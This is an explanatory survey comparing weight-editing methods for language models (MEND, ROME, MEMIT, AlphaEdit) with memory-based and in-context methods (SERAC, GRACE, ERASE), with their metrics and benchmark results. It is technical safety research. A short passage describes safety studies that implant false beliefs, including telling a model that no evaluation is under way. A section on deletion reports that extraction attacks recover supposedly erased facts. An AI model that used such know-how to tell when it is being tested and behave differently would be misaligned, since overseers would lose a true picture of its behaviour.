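# Weight editing versus memory-based and in-context editing of language models

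## What a correction to a language model has to do

Knowledge editing, also called model editing, is the practice of changing one thing that a language model says without retraining it. A language model is a program that continues text, and it learns facts from its training text. Some of those facts are wrong from the start, and others go out of date, as when a country changes its prime minister. Retraining can correct them, but it is expensive. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) cites 21 days on 2,048 processors and more than $2.4 million for training LLaMA, an early open model from Meta.

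Researchers have proposed two approaches that take less computation than retraining. Weight editing changes the numbers inside the model. Memory-based and in-context editing leave those numbers alone and keep the correction in a separate store or in the text the model reads before it answers. Advocates of the two approaches disagree about which works better and, to some extent, about how to judge whether a correction has worked.

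### Weights, hidden states and the prompt

GPT-2 XL, which many editing papers experiment on, contains 1.5 billion numbers called weights or parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every user and question. The model's input, called the prompt, is the question plus any text the operator has placed before it.

The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. That list passes through a stack of layers, and its value after any given layer is the token's hidden state at that point. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write one step of the process as

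h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state after layer l. Attention produces a(l), which brings in information from earlier tokens. A small network inside the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), produces m(l) and works on one token at a time. The weights determine what each layer adds. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is how it completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle".

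A model's weights persist from one text to the next, but its hidden states last only while it processes a single text. A correction can go into the weights, which slightly changes what the layers compute for every user. It can also go into the prompt, as a sentence stating the new fact, or into a separate memory that software consults whenever a question arrives. Such a memory may supply a sentence for the prompt, an answer from a second model, or a replacement for a hidden state partway through the computation.

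### An edit and its scope

The standard example of an edit is "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". It dates from after Johnson replaced Theresa May, when a model trained on older text might still answer with her name. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, call this pair of question and new answer the edit descriptor. They define the scope of the edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer changes because of it. A successful edit changes the model's answers to the inputs in that set and no others.

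One short descriptor bears on a surprising range of questions:

- Rephrasings, such as "Who is the prime minister of the UK?", should get the new answer.
- Logical consequences are in scope as well. "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" both depend on the edit, although "Boris Johnson" is the answer to neither.
- Similar-looking questions may lie outside the scope. "Who was the UK prime minister in 2018?" should still get "Theresa May".
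- Unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for, should get whatever answer they got before.

A question's wording is a poor guide to whether an edit should change its answer. In one of Mitchell and colleagues' datasets, an edit changes the class of the ship USS Lawrence. The edit must not change the answer to a question about USS Sumner, even though that question uses almost the same words. It must change the answer to a true-or-false question about the Lawrence's former class.

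Sometimes nobody can say exactly where the scope of an edit ends. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model edited to say that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The edit alone does not determine whether the length of the Earth's year also changes or some other mechanism preserves it, so they wrote several paragraphs of background for each false fact they wanted to implant. Most editing research avoids this difficulty by sticking to facts of the form subject, relation, object, where at least the nearest consequences are clear.

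### The four tests

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) sets out three properties an edit should have. Reliability means the edited model gives the new answer to the exact question the edit specified. Generality (or generalization) means it also gives the new answer when someone rephrases the question. Locality, which some papers call specificity, means answers to unrelated questions do not change.

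Locality has a simple formula in Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*. For n unrelated questions x₁ to xₙ, it amounts to

locality = (1/n) × Σ 1[edited(xᵢ) = original(xᵢ)]

The bracket is 1 if the edited and original models give the same answer and 0 if they differ. If 97 out of 100 answers are unchanged, locality is 97 percent. Because the comparison is with the original model's answer, not the true one, a wrong answer outside the scope of the edit still counts toward locality if it stays the same. Reliability and generality have the same form but compare the edited model's answer with the desired new one.

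Papers differ in how they measure these properties. The 2021 paper by Mitchell and colleagues defines locality by how far the model's probabilities shift, which can reveal changes too small to alter the top answer. The 2022 paper reports "drawdown", the share of out-of-scope answers that change, so zero is the best score.

These three tests don't cover logical consequences very well. The rephrasings in a typical test change the wording only slightly, and a model could pass by attaching a stock answer to a familiar question. Yao and colleagues therefore added a fourth test, portability, with three kinds of question. Some replace the subject with an alias, such as "ping pang" for table tennis. Others reverse the relation. If an edit makes Babur the father of Nebaioth, a question about Babur's son should get the answer "Nebaioth". The rest require one further step of inference. After an edit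 that changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should say that he studied in Ann Arbor, not Dublin.

That last kind of question is fair only if the model already has the linking fact, in this case where the University of Michigan is. Yao and colleagues checked this by having the unedited model predict the missing item and keeping a question only if the right answer was among the model's ten most likely. A wrong answer after the edit is therefore more likely to mean that the model failed to combine two facts than that it lacked one of them. The check is loose, though, because the model would not normally give an answer it ranks tenth.

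These four tests mostly cover facts. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) also tests edited models on mathematical reasoning problems, because an edit should preserve general abilities. An edited model might answer unrelated trivia questions as it did before and still be worse at arithmetic.

### One edit or many

Researchers usually make a single edit, test the model and undo the edit before moving on to the next example. This is convenient for measuring a method, but an operator with a list of corrections would want to keep all of them.

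In sequential editing, also called lifelong editing, each edit starts from the model that the previous edits produced. Hartvigsen and colleagues require that after every edit, the latest correction works, the earlier corrections still work, and the model behaves as it originally did on its training data. A weight editor changes an already altered model each time, while a memory-based method adds or adjusts entries in a store. Batch editing, a related setting, applies many corrections at once. Reliability measured on a thousand single edits, each made to the original model, does not show whether the corrections would work in a model that carries all thousand.

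### zsRE and CounterFact

Most of the literature uses two collections of test questions. The older, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), is a question-answering dataset from 2017 that editing researchers adapted. Its rephrasings come from back-translation, in which software translates a question into another language and back. Each of the 10,000 records in the version Meng and colleagues used has a factual statement, a paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact.

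The test is easy, since GPT-2 XL scored 22.2 percent on the "new" answers before any editing. The check on unrelated facts was also too insensitive to show much, because a fact drawn at random from a huge pool is seldom closely related to the edited one. The seven editing set-ups that Meng and colleagues ran all scored between 23.2 and 24.9 percent on that check, compared with 24.2 percent for the unedited model.

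CounterFact was designed to be a harder test. It contains 21,919 records, each built around a deliberately false statement, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Because the statement is false, the model initially rates it as unlikely, so a high score after the edit can hardly come from what the model had already learned. Each record also includes two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects, for which the original answer is true and should not change. For example, Robert Millikan was also a physicist, and an edit about Curie should not make the model say that Millikan worked in medicine.

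*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) explains that zsRE and CounterFact are scored differently. For zsRE, the score is the share of tokens in the desired answer that the model ranks first. For CounterFact, the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. An edited model can therefore pass on CounterFact even when a third answer is more probable than both, and a user would then never see the correction.

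Later test sets, notably MQuAKE and RippleEdits, focus on the consequences of a correction. If Keir Starmer replaces Rishi Sunak as prime minister, the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse must change too. In these tests, the model writes freely and a program searches its text for an accepted answer. This is closer to ordinary use but produces false matches. In one example from Pohl and colleagues, the prompt concerned where the Italian politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, and the matching word, "Rome", appeared in a later sentence about his birthplace.

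### What an edit is for

All of these tests compare answers, so a model with altered weights and an unaltered model with a note in its prompt can earn the same score. Whether comparing answers is enough depends on the purpose of the edit.

Some researchers want the model itself to hold the new fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) criticises the field at length but still argues that models should be able to learn new facts over time and that people should be able to control individual beliefs in them. Slocum and colleagues are motivated by AI safety and want an implanted fact to behave like one from the original training. Their measure, "belief depth", covers whether the model uses the fact in loosely related tasks, whether it maintains the fact when challenged, and whether its hidden states represent the fact as they represent true statements. "Belief" here refers to those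 measurable properties, whether or not a language model believes things as a person does.

The opposing view is that the whole system should answer correctly, wherever the fact is stored. Pinter and Elhadad argued in 2023 that language models should not serve as editable stores of knowledge about the world, and recommended, as one alternative, updating the documents that a retrieval system searches. *Knowledge Updating? No More Model Editing!* (2025) also favours supplying the knowledge as context.

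A scoring rule in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) shows how far apart these aims are. Sutradhar and Roger want a model to accept a false statement as true during a safety evaluation, so they put the statement in the prompt, for instance that no evaluation is under way. If the model acts on the statement but remarks that "the provided facts say" so, they count a failure, because the model is treating the statement as something it was given. For a help desk operator, the same remark would be harmless, and perhaps welcome, since it tells the customer where the information came from.

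The two aims also give two meanings to the claim that an editing method is sound. One is that the correction takes hold and the model's other knowledge and abilities survive, which is the main concern of Ren and colleagues. The other, which concerns Slocum and colleagues, is that the method does what it is said to do, so a method advertised as changing a model's knowledge must change more than a few stock replies. A weight edit might do no damage and still be unsound in this second sense. A sentence in the prompt cannot damage the weights, and it can be called shallow only if someone claims that it has made the fact part of the model's own knowledge.

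### Where each method puts the correction

The table covers the main methods in this debate. Some of them need gradients, which are calculations of how to change each of the model's internal numbers to make a desired answer more likely.

| Method | Location of the edit | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | Weights | Weights, hidden states and gradients |
| ROME | Weights of one layer | Weights, hidden states and gradients |
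| MEMIT | Weights of several layers | Weights, hidden states and gradients |
| AlphaEdit | Weights | Weights, hidden states and gradients |
| SERAC | Separate memory, with two small helper models | Inputs and outputs only |
| GRACE | Codebook attached to a layer inside the model | Hidden states and gradients; weights unchanged |
| IKE | Prompt, with worked examples | Prompt only |
| Retrieval | Store of texts, copied into the prompt as needed | Prompt only |

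The entries for MEND and GRACE cause confusion. MEND changes the model's weights and SERAC does not, but the two often appear together, as in the survey *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), and the same Stanford-based group made both. Like SERAC, GRACE leaves the weights unchanged, but it has to read and replace hidden states while the model is running, so someone who can only send text to a model and receive text back cannot use it. Yao and colleagues list GRACE among methods that add parameters to the model, while Ren and colleagues list it among those with an external memory.

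Many companies offer their models only as an online service, which limits how customers can correct them. A customer can put a correction in the prompt, or route some questions to another model as SERAC does, but cannot run MEND, ROME or GRACE. Someone who has the weights can use all of these methods, but some are harder to deploy than others. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) points out that GRACE's extra modules and SERAC's helper models do not fit the standard software for serving language models, whereas a model with edited weights keeps its original structure and runs on that software unchanged.

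## The case for changing the model's weights

After an operator edits a model's weights, nobody has to add a reminder to the prompt or search a document store before each question. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes in-context edits as temporary and weight edits as infused into the model.

The edited model is also the same size as before, so answering a question takes no more computation than it did. Retrieval adds work each time the model answers. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) lists the delay of a search, the extra text the model has to read, and the storage for a large index, all of which grow with the number of corrections. *In-Context Editing* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system which must always carry its corrections in the prompt becomes slow and expensive, and that the corrections may start to conflict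 with one another. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) similarly criticizes methods such as SERAC and GRACE, whose memories keep growing because nothing removes outdated entries.

A correction in the prompt can also fail. In experiments from *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), a model that read an outdated text often repeated the old fact even though the same prompt contained the correction.

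*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) also raises a longer-term hope that a model may be able to relate facts to each other when they are all in its weights, which would help with indirect questions where fetching one passage isn't enough. But it also reports that retrieval is still well ahead on the tests it used.

Some researchers go further and don't count the alternatives as editing. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (2026) classes methods that don't change the weights as retrieval, "rather than genuine parameter editing". This makes sense if the aim is for the model itself to hold the fact. But as *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) points out, a fact in the weights carries no record of where it came from, so nobody can cite, audit or cleanly retract it.

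### Deleting information

The argument for weight editing is strongest when the goal is to remove something, such as a private address that the model memorised in training. An instruction not to reveal the address leaves it in the weights. A cleverly worded prompt may still extract it, and anyone with a copy of the weights can omit the instruction. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) recommends editing the weights for both reasons.

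The weight editors of the time did not delete facts well. In the same paper's experiments on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, attackers recovered "deleted" facts 38 percent of the time after edits by methods such as ROME. An attack counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a limited list of guesses. *REVS* (2024), a method designed for deletion, resisted extraction better than six alternatives. But *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) found that an attacker who sees the change to the weights can use it to work out what the editor wanted to erase. Deletion is therefore a good reason to edit weights, but the edits can't yet be trusted to achieve it.

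### MEND: learning to adjust a gradient

The obvious way to change the weights is fine-tuning, or training the model a little more on the correction. Fine-tuning on only one example tends to overfit. The model learns the new answer to that exact question, but it may still get rephrased versions wrong and change its answers to unrelated questions.

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from the fine-tuning gradient and trains a small network to turn it into a better change. The difficulty is size. A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has a gradient of 100 million numbers, far too many to feed into a small network. For a single token, however, the gradient always has a simple form:

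gradient = δ uᵀ

Here u is the vector that enters the layer, and δ records how the error would change if each number leaving the layer changed. The expression δuᵀ is an outer product, a table in which every entry of δ is multiplied by every entry of u. Two vectors of 10,000 numbers therefore determine all 100 million entries. An edit with MEND has three steps:

1. Run the model on the question and the desired answer, and record u and δ for each weight matrix that MEND may change.
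2. Feed u and δ to the editor network, which returns adjusted vectors ũ and δ̃.
3. Subtract their product from the weights: W_new = W − α δ̃ ũᵀ, where α is a step size that MEND also learns.

If the edit involves several tokens, MEND does this for each token and adds up the results.

The editor network begins by returning its inputs unchanged, so an untrained MEND is just fine-tuning. In training, it makes a trial edit and then checks the edited model on a rephrased question x′ with answer y′, and on an unrelated input z. Two losses score the result:

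L_edit = −log p_new(y′ | x′)

L_loc = KL( p_old(· | z) ‖ p_new(· | z) )

L_edit is low when the edited model gives the new answer to the rephrased question. L_loc uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the original and edited models assign the same probabilities and increases as those probabilities move apart. Training adjusts the editor network to minimise 0.1 × L_edit + L_loc. The language model's own weights don't change until someone makes a real edit.

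Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated the method on a small question-answering model. After they changed its answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" to "Boris Johnson", the model also gave his name for "Who is the UK PM?" and still named Narendra Modi as India's prime minister. But after they edited the model to name Andrés Manuel López Obrador as president of Mexico, it also wrongly named him as vice president.

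On GPT-J, MEND succeeded on 88 percent of edits, compared with 80 percent for fine-tuning. It did worse with many edits at once, because it computes each change separately and sums them. On a small model, success fell from 98 percent for one edit to 67 percent for 125.

### ROME: a layer as a store of keys and values

Unlike MEND, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), from 2022, depends on a theory of where a model stores its facts. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL 1,000 factual statements and added random noise to the tokens naming the subject, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one hidden state at a time to its noise-free value. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. In the middle layers, the MLPs contributed much more to this effect than attention did. Meng and colleagues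 concluded that these MLPs recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

They treat the second weight matrix in such an MLP, W, as a store of keys and values. W maps a key vector k, which identifies the subject, to a value vector v, which encodes what the model recalls about that subject, so Wk = v.

Suppose someone wants the model to place Seattle's Space Needle in Paris. ROME averages the key over short texts that end in "Space Needle" to get k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" without much changing how it completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, it writes the pair into the matrix:

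W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired value and the current one. C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse shifts the change away from directions that ordinary text uses heavily.

A key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let each value be a single number, with 4 meaning "Seattle" and 7 meaning "Paris", and let W be the row (4, 0). The Space Needle has the key (1, 1), and Pike Place Market, which is also in Seattle, has the key (1, 0). Multiplying W by either key gives 4. The edit should raise the Space Needle's value to 7 and leave the market's at 4.

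- **Without C**, the change is 3 × (1, 1) / 2 = (1.5, 1.5), and W becomes (5.5, 1.5). The Space Needle now gets 7, but the market gets 5.5, halfway to Paris.
- **With C**, suppose the sample contains the key (1, 0) nine times and (0, 1) once. C then has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and C⁻¹k\* is (1/9, 1). The change is (0.3, 2.7), and W becomes (4.3, 2.7). The Space Needle gets 7 and the market 4.3.

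The edited fact comes out exactly right with or without C. Using C reduces the damage to a fact with a similar key but doesn't remove it.

### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME writes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands together. It looks for the change Δ that gives the smallest total squared error over the old facts and the new ones:

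Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ holds the keys of all the new facts, R holds the gaps between their desired and current values, and C₀ stands for the keys already in use. This is a compromise, so a new fact may not get exactly its desired value. If C₀ equals C in the small example, the Space Needle gets about 5.6 instead of 7, and the market gets about 4.2.

MEMIT also spreads the edit across several layers, which keeps the change to each one small. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8. The change to layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, the change to layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on. MEMIT recomputes the hidden states after changing each layer.

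In the 2022 tests, MEMIT put 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J, which then answered 96.7 percent of the edited questions correctly, up from 26.4 percent. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell only slightly, from 27.0 to 26.6 percent. With the same 10,000 edits, MEND and ROME both left the model less accurate on the edited questions than it was before editing.

A MEMIT edit adds no computation when the model answers, but preparing a model for editing used to be slow. Estimating C₀ for GPT-J took 36 hours on one graphics processor. Gupta and colleagues showed in 2025 that less than 0.3 percent of the original sample is enough, which cuts the preparation to minutes.

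### AlphaEdit: changing only the unused directions

MEMIT trades new facts against old ones, and in sequential editing the small errors add up. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid the trade. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find the directions that those keys do not use, known as the null space. A projection matrix P then removes every other direction from the change, so that

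(W + ΔP) K₀ = W K₀

The stored keys return the same values as before, whatever the size of Δ. Another term in AlphaEdit's objective protects the facts that earlier edits wrote.

In the small example, suppose (1, 0) is the only stored key. The projection removes the first component of the change, which becomes (0, 3) if one ignores a term that AlphaEdit adds to keep changes small. W is then (4, 3), the Space Needle gets 7, and the market gets exactly 4. However, AlphaEdit could not edit a subject with the key (2, 0), because that key lies entirely in the direction the stored key uses. In a real model, hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as unused if the stored keys use it very little.

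AlphaEdit made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches, using CounterFact. Afterwards, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.9 percent of edits, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT. But locality, measured on neighbouring subjects, fell to 67.9 percent from 89.5 percent in the unedited model. AlphaEdit's mathematical guarantee of preserving other knowledge covers the keys in its sample, which may not include those of neighbouring subjects.

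Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores and got an even higher one, 99.8 percent, on the newer Qwen2.5-3B. But fewer than half of the edits worked on Gemma-2 and Phi-3, and they suspect the design of those models is the cause. Gemma-2, for instance, rescales the MLP's output after the matrix that AlphaEdit changes, and AlphaEdit's calculation does not account for that. Performance also declined when they made far more edits than the original study did.

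### Scoring edits as ordinary answers

By 2025, papers on weight editing routinely reported reliability above 95 percent. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether users would see similar reliability. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering collections, and edited a model only on questions it had got wrong. After each single edit, they asked the model the question again and had another language model judge the full reply. The average success rate across six methods on Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5 percent.

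That average includes GRACE (1.2 percent) and WISE (21.6 percent), neither of which edits the original weights. The other four methods averaged 52 percent (fine-tuning 61.1, ROME 58.5, MEMIT 55.2 and MEND 33.3). Weight editing therefore did better than the overall average, though still far below 95 percent.

Most of the gap comes from how earlier papers scored the answers. They used teacher forcing, in which the test program feeds the model the correct answer token by token and checks only whether it predicts each next token. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets "Wilhelm" wrong, the program supplies "Wilhelm" anyway and asks the model to predict "Conrad". The earlier tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, so they didn't show what the model would have written next. They were easier, too, because they asked the question with no instructions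 around it and gave partial credit for matching tokens.

Yang and colleagues then changed these conditions one at a time, on 3,000 questions with Llama 3 8B. The judge accepted 78.3 percent of answers from the model edited with ROME when it received instructions and generated text freely, but its output was cut off at the length of the correct answer. The judge accepted only 55.6 percent when the model generated text until it stopped on its own. Some models kept repeating the answer. One model, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, correctly began with "April 1st" but then added that April 1st "ends at noon on April 2nd".

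The near-perfect scores were therefore real but narrow. They measured whether an edit makes the right answer come out first, but a user reads the whole reply. Yang and colleagues still consider weight editing worth pursuing.

AlphaEdit was not among their six methods, and it is unclear whether it would have done better. Suresh and Hariharan found that models edited with AlphaEdit wrote incoherent text even when the usual scores were high, but they could not tell whether the editing or a bug in the published code was the cause.

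### Asking the opposite question

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether an edited model has learned what a fact means or has only linked a name to an answer. They applied nine methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to two models, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. One edit changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but should not give that answer when the prompt ends in "is not".

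Edited models often gave the new answer even when the prompt was negated. On Llama 3 8B with CounterFact edits, AlphaEdit's model gave the new answer to 95.6 percent of the ordinary prompts and 73.1 percent of the negated ones. For MEMIT, the figures were 98.2 and 69.4 percent. In the reverse test, Liu and colleagues used AlphaEdit to write negated statements, such as that her language is *not* English, and then asked the ordinary question. In 83 percent of cases, the model gave the answer that the edit had ruled out.

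The design of these methods helps explain the result. They take the key at the last token of the subject's name, here "Darrieux", before the model reaches "is" or "is not". The key is therefore the same for both, so the edited layer returns the same value, and only later processing can use the "not".

Liu and colleagues also asked models to judge whether the edited statement was true or false. On Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT's reliability on CounterFact was 93.4 percent, but the edited model called the new statement true only 37.3 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

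Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is stronger than their numbers support. On the Wiki-Counterfact dataset, the model edited with AlphaEdit gave the edited answer to 65.4 percent of ordinary prompts but only 4.2 percent of negated ones, and MEMIT showed a similar difference. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) also found that language models misjudge negated statements even without editing, and that using AlphaEdit to write in negated facts did not solve the problem. Some of the failures may therefore come from the underlying model. However, edited models also do poorly on the true-or-false test, which contains no negation. An edit can thus have a high reliability score even when the model cannot use it in a slightly different task.

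### Training on fuller answers

AlphaEdit's constraint protects other facts from an edit, but the negation results suggest that it does not improve the model's understanding of the edited fact. Other methods change what the model learns from.

*EtCon* (2025) addresses the problem that Yang and colleagues identified, which is that optimising an edit with the correct preceding tokens in place leaves the model fragile when it has to continue from its own words. EtCon edits the weights, then uses reinforcement learning on complete answers that the model writes itself. In tests where the model wrote freely and stopped naturally, and a language model judged the answers, EtCon improved reliability and generality by 35 to 50 percent over strong alternatives.

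Qi and colleagues had proposed a different remedy in 2024. Despite its name, their In-Context Editing is a form of weight editing. They blame overfitting on the target that fine-tuning uses, which gives the desired answer a probability of 1 and everything else 0. A model with the new fact in its prompt already produces something richer, a whole spread of plausible ways to answer and continue. Their method trains the weights to reproduce that spread without the prompt. For a question q and a context c that states the new fact, the loss is

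L = L_FT + λ KL( p(x | c, q) ‖ p(x | q) )

L_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which trains the model to give the desired answer. The KL term is zero when the model responds the same way with and without the context. At each step, the method treats the current model's responses with the context as fixed, moves the responses without the context a little closer to them, and then recomputes both.

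On a set of recent facts, with Llama-2-7b-chat, In-Context Editing scored 61.0 percent on portability, compared with 36.6 for ROME and 37.0 for MEMIT. Its locality was 46.4 percent, against about 30 for each of them. But plain fine-tuning, when well tuned, reached 59.3 percent on portability and 41.5 on locality, so most of the advantage over ROME and MEMIT did not depend on the new loss. Removing the context from In-Context Editing did lower its portability on zsRE, from 55.5 to 46.0 percent. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works only if the model attends to a fact in its prompt and can generalise from it. In-context editing relies on the same ability each time the model answers a question.

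## The case for keeping corrections outside the weights

In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) oppose weight editing as a way to keep models factual, however well any one method performs. They doubt that a language model is a suitable place to keep facts. Training teaches it to continue text plausibly, so if most people wrote that Los Angeles is the capital of California, we should expect the model to write that too. They cite an early test in which a 2019 model filled in the blank correctly in about 26.5 percent of 51,000 factual statements.

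Models have improved since then. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 open models on six kinds of fact, such as capital cities and book authors. Recall rose from 13 percent in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to 78 percent in the Ministral-3 family, whose largest model has 14 billion. But Pinter and Elhadad have two other arguments that don't depend on how much a model knows.

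One argument for keeping corrections outside the weights is that there are too many facts to edit one by one. There are an estimated 100 million or more notable facts, based on the number of items in the public database Wikidata, and news changes facts faster than anyone can edit them. An editor who corrects only some of them has to choose which, and this biases the model, probably towards popular subjects.

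The other argument is about consistency. If an edit makes a man called Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, it must also make him the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. Updating a large set of connected facts consistently is NP-hard even in symbolic systems designed for the task, so no known algorithm is fast in every case as the set grows.

Pinter and Elhadad prefer to keep facts in a separate collection that the model consults. Changing a fact is then like updating a database, and the system can cite its source. A collection also handles volume better, because software can add news articles as they appear, without anyone turning them into individual edits. It doesn't automatically keep related facts consistent, however, since adding Jack Depp's father to a database doesn't add his sister. The main advantage of a database for consistency is that people can read and check the entries.

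### Outdated entries in the store

An outside store can also contradict itself. After Queen Elizabeth II died, an operator could add an article saying that Charles was now king, but an older entry might still name Elizabeth as Scotland's head of state. A search for Scotland's head of state could return the older entry. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge*, designed a method called ERASE that revises old entries whenever a new document arrives:

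1. It searches the store for the entries most similar to the new document.
2. A language model labels each of these entries as supported, unaffected or now false. Where possible, it rewrites the false ones as true statements.
3. The language model extracts new facts from the document and adds them to the store.

Each entry also has a dated record of when it was true or false. In a question-answering test on a stream of news articles, ERASE was about 13 percentage points more accurate than ordinary retrieval with Mixtral-8x7B and about 6 points more accurate with Llama 3 8B.

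ERASE was less successful with indirect consequences. In one test, simulated people talk about their lives, and a new job also changes who a person's colleagues are. For facts that had changed at least twice, ERASE with Llama 3 8B was right 31.7 percent of the time, compared with 32.1 percent for a system that stored similar short facts but never revised them. Li and colleagues found that the search often missed entries that needed to change, and that the models had trouble inferring the indirect changes. Mixtral scored 54.3 percent when it could read the whole conversation, compared with 27.2 percent with ERASE, but reading the whole conversation took about 7,300 tokens per question instead of 1,700.

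ERASE therefore helps with direct contradictions but leaves the consistency problem largely unsolved. It also lets a language model rewrite the store, and Li and colleagues warn that the model's mistakes could build up over many thousands of documents.

### Whether models follow the text they receive

A correction stored outside the weights is useful only if the model relies on it. Pinter and Elhadad concede that GPT-3 often gave outdated answers from its training even when the prompt contained newer information. They also accept that weight editing is useful for studying how models work.

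Recent models follow the prompt much more reliably, at least in simple cases. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, each preceded by a sentence giving a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4 percent. The rates fell to 85.1 and 84.0 percent when the false sentence came after the model's own answer in the conversation. In that setting, all five models were more likely to keep their own answer when the fact was well known. A correction is therefore more likely to work if the model sees it before answering.

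Smaller open models are less predictable. Fouilhé and colleagues put a false statement about a country's capital in the prompt and then asked for the capital. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, though this varied between model families. The wording of the question also mattered. With Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points. All 31 models were more likely to follow a fluent passage of about 120 tokens than the one-line false statement. This suggests that operators should write corrections as short paragraphs.

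*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that context is least likely to change a model's answer when the fact changes over time or is disputed. That would be a serious problem for in-context editing, since changing facts are the ones that most need updating. Jeripity Venkata found that how often editors had revised a fact on Wikidata had no separate effect, but the questions in that study were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

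### SERAC: a second model for the corrected questions

SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, deals with the problem of ignored text by training a second model to use it. An edit memory stores the corrections as text. A scope classifier, g, estimates the probability that a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. A counterfactual model, h, answers the question as if the edit were true. For a question x, SERAC finds the edit z\* with the highest probability and applies this rule:

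- If g(z\*, x) ≥ 0.5, the answer is h(z\*, x).
- If g(z\*, x) < 0.5, the original model answers as usual.

Mitchell and colleagues train the two helper models separately, using example edits with questions inside and outside their scope. Neither needs access to the original model's weights, so the same helpers worked with T5 question-answering models of several sizes. Adding edits one at a time has the same effect as adding them all at once, because each edit is stored as a separate entry in the memory.

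In a test with ten simultaneous edits and difficult questions like those about USS Lawrence and USS Sumner, SERAC succeeded on 91.3 percent of the questions within the scope of an edit, compared with 47.8 percent for MEND. SERAC changed 2.8 percent of the answers that should have stayed the same, and MEND changed 25.5 percent.

Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier. On difficult questions within the scope of an edit, the classifier was right 85.5 percent of the time and the counterfactual model 98.7 percent. In a separate fact-checking test, the classifier was right about only 70.6 percent of difficult claims outside the scope. One version of the classifier turns each text into a list of numbers and measures the distance between them. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this may not separate a claim of 105,000 coronavirus deaths from a claim of 111,000. A slower version, which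 reads the edit and the question together, did better.

They also tested the system without the counterfactual model. The same classifier retrieved the edit, but the original model answered with the edit in its prompt. On the easier questions, success fell from 98.6 to 48.7 percent. This is weak evidence against in-context editing today, because the original model was a T5 with 770 million parameters, fine-tuned to answer questions from memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 follow a simple statement in the prompt almost every time, so they have much less need for a separate counterfactual model.

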